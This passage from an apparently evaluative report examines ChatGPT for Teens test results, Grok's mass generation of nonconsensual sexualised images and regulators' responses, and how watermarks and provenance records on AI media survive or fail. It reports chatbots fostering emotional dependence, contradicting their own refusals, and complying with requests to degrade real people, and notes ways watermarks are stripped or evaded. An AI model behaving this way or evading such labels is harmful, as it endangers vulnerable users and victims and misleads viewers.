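Other updates are less informative. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. It reports that safe answers improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but does not give the scores before and after. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new estimate of how many are in distress. If the share showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, user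 growth alone would have raised their weekly number by about 150,000.

These publications partly meet Adler's request. But each one compares a model with its predecessor, using tests that change between releases, so together they do not form a consistent record over time.

OpenAI dropped the erotica plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that investors and staff worried about safety and that ChatGPT's predictions of users' ages were wrong more than 10% of the time. OpenAI relies on the same kind of prediction to find teenagers who have registered as adults.

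### What ChatGPT for Teens promised

OpenAI began letting parents link their accounts to their teenagers' in September 2025. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company promised that if its systems detected possible self-harm, trained staff would review the case and contact the parents if they saw signs of acute distress. It accepted that there would be some false alarms and said it preferred them to staying silent. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, called the controls "a good starting point".

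ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI applies to teenagers' accounts, and it has no separate model of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) made these main promises:

- Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets the teen version automatically.
- Protections covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content are on by default.
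- Linked parents can block ChatGPT at set times and receive alerts "in limited high-risk situations", with new alerts for eating disorders.
- ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.
- Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away, and other reminders warn them before they share sensitive images.
- Homework reminders steer pupils who want a quick answer towards Study Mode, which guides them through the problem. Parents can schedule hours when new chats start in that mode.

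OpenAI also said it had begun adding tests for under-18 users to its system cards. Most of these promises describe features that an outsider can check by opening an account.

### Answers before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT that summer and repeated the same tests after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half before 18 August and half after. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

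Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. When testers posed as a 13-year-old girl with an eating disorder, it refused to help her hide her behaviour from her mother, recognised dangerous physical symptoms and told her to see a doctor. The Institute's clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than in July.

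The main complaint was about crisis referrals. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded how often ChatGPT named a hotline.

| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
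| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The overall fall amounts to about 20 prompts. If the answers varied independently, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. The share of answers that offered any resource, including a doctor or a general medical service, fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that chance could easily explain. The share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT seems to have moved from recommending hotlines towards recommending adults, which is good advice for many teenagers but not for those who are afraid of the adults at home.

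Other changes are harder to defend. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. Urgent language, such as advice to call emergency services, fell from 88% of these answers to 78%. Answers were about half as long, but they used more clinical vocabulary and read at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one. ChatGPT also supplied a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the psychiatrists thought none of the 30 needed one.

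The Institute requires a referral rate of 95% for severe harms. ChatGPT fell short of that rate for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. Under the Institute's rules, a failure of this kind is enough for the worst safety rating. ChatGPT had also missed the overall standard before the launch, so the rating is not evidence that the teen version made matters worse.

The before-and-after comparison cannot settle that question either, because the model may also have changed, as the Institute acknowledges. In August, OpenAI released new versions of its GPT-5.6 models while keeping the July versions in its coding and work products. Sending the same prompts from teen and adult accounts on the same days would separate the two possible causes. If ChatGPT also stopped naming hotlines for depression on adult accounts, the new model would be the likelier cause. OpenAI has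 since said that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, applies its limits for under-18s more consistently. The Institute could check this claim with its existing prompts.

ChatGPT did poorly on the promise about emotional dependence under both versions. When a tester said friends were worried about how much time she spent talking to ChatGPT, it replied, as it had in July, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It turned down romance but offered to keep chatting as a friend, and it talked about its favourite colour and the things it enjoyed. It sometimes said it would not act out a violent scene and then did so in the next sentence. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the research, said such humanlike language is "not OK for kids" (KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*).

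The reminders changed little. With Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 of them, compared with about 80% before the launch. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports OpenAI's figure that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on ChatGPT without a break, but those users need the reminder most.

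### Teenagers registered as adults

None of the teen protections help a 13-year-old whose registered age is 19 unless OpenAI notices that the user is younger. The Institute opened several accounts with a registered age of 19 and had testers behave like young adolescents for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. The prompts were about middle-school homework, puberty and needing a parent's permission, and some testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

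The test used a thousand prompts but only several accounts, and OpenAI classifies accounts rather than prompts. With five accounts, for example, a system that correctly moved 45% of such users would still miss all five about one time in 20. OpenAI's prediction also uses signals that are barely available from a week-old account, such as how someone uses ChatGPT over time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many real teenagers the system finds.

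Telling ChatGPT "I am 13" was not enough to switch the user to the teen version within a week. OpenAI promised to default to that version when a user's age is in doubt, and a user saying she is 13 ought to create enough doubt. A parent who sees a reply suited to a 13-year-old could also wrongly take it as proof that the teen protections are on.

### The alerts that did not arrive

To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or had an eating disorder, and made the problem explicit within the first few exchanges. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

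Alerts did arrive in the longer crisis tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account. Psychiatrists considered 541 of them serious enough for a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and one three days after. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, and the parent again got two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on those subjects. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentioned suicide for the first time might not trigger an alert.

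OpenAI told the Institute, which had sent it a draft to check, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. An OpenAI spokesman told NPR that the testers "didn't wait long enough". The company also told Engadget that a technical problem might have delayed messages, and that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. The Institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its findings because the accounts linked for longer had produced no alerts either.

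OpenAI's explanation fits most of the evidence about alerts. The accounts that produced them had weeks of troubling history but had also been linked for weeks, so the results don't show which of the two led to the alerts. Only tests of new accounts linked for more than three hours can show that, and the Institute has said only that there were several. If there were four, a system that sent an alert half the time would send none for all four about 6% of the time. It also matters whether the three hours had passed before the conversation began or only by the time it ended. The Institute learned of the waiting period before it published and could have repeated the test within days, so its decision to publish with an editorial note instead weakens its strongest claim.

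A three-hour wait cannot explain the three-day delay, so the objection does not undermine that finding, although the delay occurred before the launch. Nor does it undermine the Institute's findings on referrals, friendly language, role-play, homework and age detection. OpenAI's remark about the bulk of the testing cannot apply to those findings, because most of the prompts came from tests that lasted weeks or did not depend on a linked parent.

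The waiting period is itself a failure, because a parent who links the accounts out of fear for a child's safety that night may get no alert that night. An earlier OpenAI help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, described the alerts in detail without mentioning a wait. The current page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says that it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. OpenAI added this after the Institute's tests, so the testers had assumed, as any parent would have, that alerts would work immediately.

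A better test would link perhaps 60 new accounts and leave them for at least a day. A third would have no history, a third weeks of homework questions and a third weeks of worrying conversations. Testers would then make the same disclosure from each account. Alerts would come mainly from the last group if the Institute is right, and from all three if OpenAI is right. Other accounts would discuss ordinary sadness, to measure false alarms. For each disclosure that produced no alert, OpenAI could then say whether its software missed it or its staff saw it and decided against an alert. That distinction matters because one of the Institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a careful reviewer might well have hesitated to contact him.

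Engadget reports that the Institute receives part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Common Sense Media joined the company in January 2026 to back a youth-safety measure in California. These ties give the Institute a reason to be lenient, which makes its harsh verdict somewhat more credible. But it also campaigns on children's safety, and an alarming report attracts more attention than a mild one. Anyone can still check the transcript to see whether an answer contains a hotline number, which neither interest affects.

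### False reassurance of parents

The Institute's broader worry is that the teen version will make parents trust ChatGPT more than they should. News coverage can encourage this even when a company words its claims carefully. On launch day, the Associated Press ran a story headlined *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI had not promised such a product. ChatGPT for Teens does talk about suicide, and it should, because a good answer helps a suicidal teenager more than a change of subject.

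A parent who overestimates how reliably ChatGPT's alerts catch crises will underestimate the danger when no alert arrives, and may skip a conversation that they would otherwise have had with their child. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of teenagers have a crisis in a given month and discuss it with ChatGPT. If alerts catch 95% of these crises, the chance that a teenager had one without triggering an alert is about 1 in 1,000. If alerts catch half, it is about 1 in 100. Unreliable alerts still help the families who receive them, so the feature does net harm only if enough other parents become less vigilant because of it. Neither OpenAI nor the Institute has published evidence on how parents respond.

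OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, and the Institute found no message telling parents when the alerts became active. During those 23 days, a parent who had read the announcement could have taken the lack of such an alert as good news, although ChatGPT could not yet send one. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget he regarded the launch as "a marketing exercise". OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous independent evaluation but did not believe the tests reflected how its safeguards work in practice.

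OpenAI's help page now warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns, but parents are more likely to look at the settings screen. If that screen showed when alerts become active, parents would know when they can start to rely on them. Parents could also judge how much to rely on them if OpenAI published how many alerts it sends and how quickly.

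## Grok's limits on sexualised images of real people

In January 2026 Elon Musk's social network, X, announced limits on Grok's image generation, after users had spent two weeks getting it to undress people in photographs. Grok's maker, xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, owned X at the time. Limits on an image generator mostly protect people who may never have used it, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has copied, whereas OpenAI designed its teen protections for ChatGPT's own users.

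### The flood of images

Grok has its own account on X, which replies publicly when a user mentions it. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, described in HeadTopics' *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot harmed consumers, AGs argue*, all users got tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Deepfake Watch reports that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had warned xAI in August 2025 that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited".

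Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from the Grok account over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Researchers estimated how many of the images were sexual. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, studied an early sample for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives figures from a random sample drawn by CCDH, the group that tested whether chatbots help plan violence.

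| Estimate | Images examined | How they were classified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | A Google model, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar |
| Oh | One day's output, 5–6 January | Not stated | About 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
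| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | An OpenAI model, with all images of children checked by hand | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The last two estimates differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only women, while CCDH counted men, women and children and treated any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. The 65% figure has a margin of error below one percentage point. The estimate for images of children is less precise because CCDH scaled it up from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

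None of these figures counts victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. But even the lower estimate, 1.8 million in nine days, is about 8,300 an hour. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports that the other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour combined. The defence that people could get the same thing elsewhere is weak here, because Grok made it free and easy to undress a stranger and published the result where her acquaintances might see it.

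### What X promised on 14 January

In its first official response, X blamed users and threatened to suspend those who prompted Grok to make illegal content (quoted in TagTeam's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). On 8 January, X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism (2026) pointed out that subscribers could still use Grok to digitally undress people.

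X made a fuller announcement on 14 January, which Storey quotes in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*. X said that the Grok account would no longer permit "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", such as bikinis, and that this applied to all users. It also said it would block everyone from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", but only "where it's illegal".

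People could reach Grok in three ways, and X's promises covered them unequally.

| Where the user reached Grok | Editing a real person's photograph | Generating an image of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| The Grok account on X | Blocked everywhere | Blocked where illegal |
| The chatbot inside X | Blocked where illegal, if "generating" includes editing | Blocked where illegal |
| The standalone app and website | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

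The largest omission was the standalone app and website, which include the image and video generator Grok Imagine. X had also defined the forbidden images by clothing, although a pose or prop can degrade someone too. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

X's announcement limited the block to places "where it's illegal" but did not list the countries. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, but Ofcom (2026), the country's online-safety regulator, noted that creating or requesting one would become unlawful only on 6 February. A British user who read the announcement in January could not tell whether the block applied to images that nobody shared.

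### Praise before testing

Officials responded to the announcement within a day. Ofcom (2026), which had opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, called the measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept the investigation open. Prime Minister Keir Starmer welcomed that X was "now acting to ensure full compliance with UK law", although X had promised less than that. California Attorney General Rob Bonta ordered xAI to stop producing the images but said he appreciated its recent steps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

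Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok, but both lifted their blocks after the announcement. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters later found the chatbot still making such images, and that neither country's regulator answered the news agency's questions. A block deprives a company of users while it lasts, so by lifting theirs before checking the product, the two governments gave up their best means of getting it fixed.

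The European Commission was more careful, saying at first that it would assess the changes. On 26 January it opened an investigation, and an official said that X's measures had not convinced the Commission (Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026)). X responded by referring the Associated Press to its statement of 14 January (Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*).

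### What journalists and researchers found

The announcement seems to describe a real improvement in the Grok account's public posts. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But X published its statement late on the 14th, so the fall came before users had heard of the new limits. X said the measures were already in place, and they may explain part of the fall. The subscription requirement may explain another part, and some users had probably lost interest.

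Testers quickly found failures outside the account. Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to Grok Imagine and asked it to put them in bikinis. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that it went further than the request and produced short videos of the women stripping. The reporters could then post the clips on X, with no sign that anyone moderated them. Limiting what one account can create therefore does little for the victim if users can make the same image in the app and post it on X.

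Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* reports that AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence about the promise than it sounds, because xAI openly offered a "spicy mode" for adult content, and a nude picture of an invented person breaks none of the limits X had announced. The more relevant findings are that the app and website made far more explicit images than the X account did, and that some showed people who appeared to be minors. AI Forensics reported those images to French regulators.

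When Desmarais asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, it declined and replied that xAI had blocked such requests. The exchange is evidence only that Grok refused that one request, because a chatbot can generate a confident description of its own limits without having any information about how they work in practice.

### The Reuters tests

In the most informative test, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok. They asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, but did not ask for full nudity or sex acts. Because the reporters had agreed to take part, the test could use photographs of real people without victimising anyone.

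In the first batch, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the image would be used to degrade them. As in CCDH's tests about violence, the user's bad intent was obvious.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time, usually with a warning against making images without consent. A safeguard against these requests was therefore evidently feasible.

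Reuters repeated the exercise on 27 and 28 January, after asking xAI for comment. Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82%. The drop might suggest that the company had quietly improved the product.

A standard test for comparing two proportions shows how far the numbers support that idea. It starts by assuming that the true rate never changed, in which case the best estimate of it comes from both batches together: 74 of 98, or 75.5%. With samples of this size, the gap between two batches would then typically vary by

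√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088,

or 8.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 14.4 points is 1.64 times as large. A gap at least that big, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten (a p-value of 0.10).

Chance could therefore explain the lower rate, and Reuters said it could not tell whether the cause was changes to the model, changes of policy or randomness. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although nine people wrote all of them and some were follow-ups in the same conversation. Reuters would have needed about 130 prompts in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 67%.

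None of this weakens the main finding. Two weeks after the announcement, Grok complied with about half of such prompts even at the low end of the second batch's margin of error.

Grok's failures to produce a sexualised image are also hard to interpret. There were 24 across the two batches, but Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven. In other cases it returned an error, gave no response or drew a different person. A tester cannot tell whether a generic error was caused by a safeguard or an overloaded server.

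xAI could have settled the matter by saying what it had changed between the two batches. It did not answer that question, and repeatedly sent Reuters an automatic reply: "Legacy Media Lies."

### Images still online in June

Five months after the announcement, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to material made with Grok Imagine. Dozens led to sexualised deepfakes of women, including celebrities and an American politician, according to AI Directory's *WIRED finds Grok Imagine hosting nonconsensual sexual deepfakes*. xAI removed the links WIRED found (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)).

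The count of dozens out of hundreds can't establish Grok Imagine's failure rate, because people choose which images to share. An image that was online in June may also have been made before the January limits, but the company would then have left it up for months. Blocking new requests does not remove old images, and it makes little difference to the woman pictured whether the generator or the host failed.

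SpaceX, now the parent company, was more forthcoming with investors. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing documents put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. Investors can sue a company that hides such risks, so this figure is more credible than reassurances posted on X.

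### What Ofcom could demand

Ofcom can make X explain how it decided to release Grok, whereas journalists can only test what the tool produces. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator sends legally binding requests for information, and a company that answers inaccurately or late can expect a fine. Ofcom could also fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking its safety duties.

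In an October 2026 update, Ofcom said it had used these powers to examine how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators decided on those reports. A journalist with a subscription can see only the reporting form. The evidence also revealed a problem unrelated to undressing: in certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. X changed its service, and Ofcom dropped that part of the investigation but continued to monitor the age checks.

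Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok, which X's announcement also did not cover. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography. Its rules on illegal content generally do not apply when a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet and the image cannot be shared with other users of the chatbot.

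Ofcom obtained changes there anyway. It says the company, after Ofcom contacted it in January, blocked people from using standalone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Later SpaceXAI stopped people with UK internet addresses from generating, viewing or sharing pornography through Grok's image tools, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom had some leverage because pornographic services must check ages even when the rest of the Act does not apply to them. In February it was considering an investigation on that ground.

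The January restriction is difficult to reconcile with the tests. Guardian reporters got videos of real women from the standalone app just after the announcement, and Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok at the end of the month. Perhaps the block came into force between those dates, covered only some requests or countries, or often failed. Ofcom has not published a start date or any test results that would show which explanation is right. Ofcom's update is good evidence that the company made changes, but much weaker evidence that they work. The pornography limits also apply only in Britain.

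Ofcom has yet to decide whether X broke the law. If it provisionally finds that X did, X can respond before a final decision. Its binding requests over nine months have already led to changes to the product, while Reuters took two weeks to show that the announced limits were not enough. Regulatory investigations and press tests work best together, because published failures show a regulator where to look, and a regulator can require answers from a company that sends journalists an automatic reply.

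### Lawsuits and investigations elsewhere

The Commission's investigation into whether X identified and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before adding them was still open on 3 December 2026. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) read the three annual risk reports that X has published under this law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If platforms may choose which products to assess, their reports can be accurate but still omit the main danger.

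The Commission fined X €120 million under this law in December 2025, but over transparency. It has not fined X over Grok.

In California, Bonta has not announced an outcome to his investigation. His office told Reuters early in the year that it was "still very much underway", and Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026) lists the case as under investigation, with no entry after 16 January.

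Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia argues that X's January statements were "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the images in the standalone app and on the website. The companies could reply that X had promised only to restrict the Grok account and Grok inside X, and that a careful reader could have noticed this. But most people who read that Grok would no longer undress anyone would not have asked which versions of Grok were covered. The court may have to decide whether a statement can mislead consumers by omission. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

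In a reply reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), the company said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. This does not answer Virginia's main allegation, that the companies left out safeguards most competitors had built in from the start. Reuters' results for the three rival chatbots support Virginia on this point, at least for January 2026.

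### The EU ban on nudification tools

The Grok images also helped bring about a new law. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three prohibited acts: selling a system made to create such material, selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and using a system to create it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

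The rule on safety measures matters most for a general product like Grok. A developer that sells an image generator in the EU must now have adequate safeguards, whatever it has announced, and the rule covers both apps and social networks. Regulators still have to settle what "adequate" means. The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). A filter that stops 99 in 100 prohibited requests might still be inadequate for Grok, which posted 4.4 million images in nine days.

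The ban may also miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a fake image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. A bikini covers the body parts listed in the law, so such an image could fall outside the ban unless it also shows sexual activity. The same might be true of most of the images Reuters requested. X's January promise was stricter in this respect, since it covered revealing clothing in general.

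Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one against X. The first day of the ban gave that view some support. According to UA.News, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act. The Commission did ask Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

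## Watermarks and labels on AI-made media

The EU's ban on nudification tools aims to stop people from making certain images, whereas labels take effect after an image exists. A developer controls only the first of five steps in labelling, which is marking the file. The mark then has to survive editing and uploading, a platform has to read it, the platform has to display a label, and the viewer has to notice and understand the label. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work for only about 59% of files (0.9⁵).

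### Signed records

The most widely adopted technique attaches a record of origin to the file. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), oversees the standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. When an AI tool makes an image, it records details such as its name and any edits. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, and adds it to the record. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the record.

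The check fails if someone alters the picture or the record, but removing the whole record is easy and leaves nothing to check. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) notes that a screenshot doesn't carry the record over, and that platforms which don't support the standard may strip it out. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept or lost their records depending on how the user saved them. A signature also proves only who issued the record, so a camera could sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

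### Hidden signals

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the content itself. For images, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another learns to detect them, even after ordinary edits such as cropping or compression. For audio, SynthID hides an inaudible pattern among the frequencies. Heavy editing can still destroy these watermarks.

SynthID watermarks text by influencing the choice of words. A language model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next word. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score that looks random, then favours high-scoring candidates. A detector with the same key checks whether a text's words score higher than chance would produce.

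Watermarks are hard to detect reliably in short posts. In a simplified example, the key marks half of all candidate words as favoured, and watermarked text uses favoured words 60% of the time. Ordinary text would reach at least that share by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 if it were 200 words long, but about one time in four if it were 20 words long. The signal is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities, and thorough rewriting or translation can remove it.

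Hidden signals help only people who have a detector. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave Google's Gemini chatbot five images made by Google's own generator, after removing the visible watermarks. Gemini recognised all five. This is encouraging, but with so few images, the true detection rate could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. Detectors also tend to recognise only their own company's marks, so a negative result does not show that an image is real. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found detectors from six of them and was able to fool all but one of those detectors.

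### What the companies promised

In July 2023, leading AI developers, including Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to develop systems, such as watermarking, to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated". The developers could build such systems by themselves, but they could not ensure that result alone.

The accord that 20 companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 was better suited to this problem because its signatories included social media platforms as well as developers. They agreed to work on technology, including watermarks and signed records, to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections, but the accord did not cover the 2026 American midterms.

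According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-made video. Meta and Pinterest promised to do the same for images. OpenAI said that every Sora video carried the credentials, which it called an "industry standard signature".

### What happened to marked files

In October 2025 the Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that it contained the record, and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see.

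One video is usually too small a sample to establish a rate, but it is better evidence here than a single prompt would be in a test of a chatbot, because a platform probably processes most uploads of the same kind in the same way. Indicator ran a larger test of the labels that autumn, publishing AI-made images and videos in 516 posts on five platforms. It repeated the audit in March 2026 and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

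| Test | Material posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%); the best platform, Pinterest, labelled 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% (15 of 105) |

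Every platform except Instagram had improved. But the percentages depend on which tools the tester used, because each platform recognises only some companies' marks. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, the technical standards body for news media, attributes several failures in the March audit to this. Meta's image tool marks its pictures in a field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube do not. Pinterest detected the C2PA records in OpenAI's images but missed those in Google's. Pinterest would therefore have scored better if the auditor had posted more of OpenAI's images.

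Developers can fairly blame the platforms for some of this, but Google and Meta are both developers and platforms. In the first audit, both regularly failed to label material made with their own tools. In March, Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the C2PA's steering committee. The Post found that OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, and that customers on an expensive plan could download some videos without the visible watermark. Instructions for removing that watermark were circulating within a week of the app's release, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). OpenAI also had an invisible watermark and a detector for it, which it described as highly accurate but kept for internal use.

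Audits that use test files don't capture how users behave. AI Forensics examined search results instead, and reported that TikTok had labelled only around half of the posts containing AI-made imagery. On Instagram the share was 23%, but that was only three of 13 posts. Such counts also miss AI-made images that researchers mistake for real ones.

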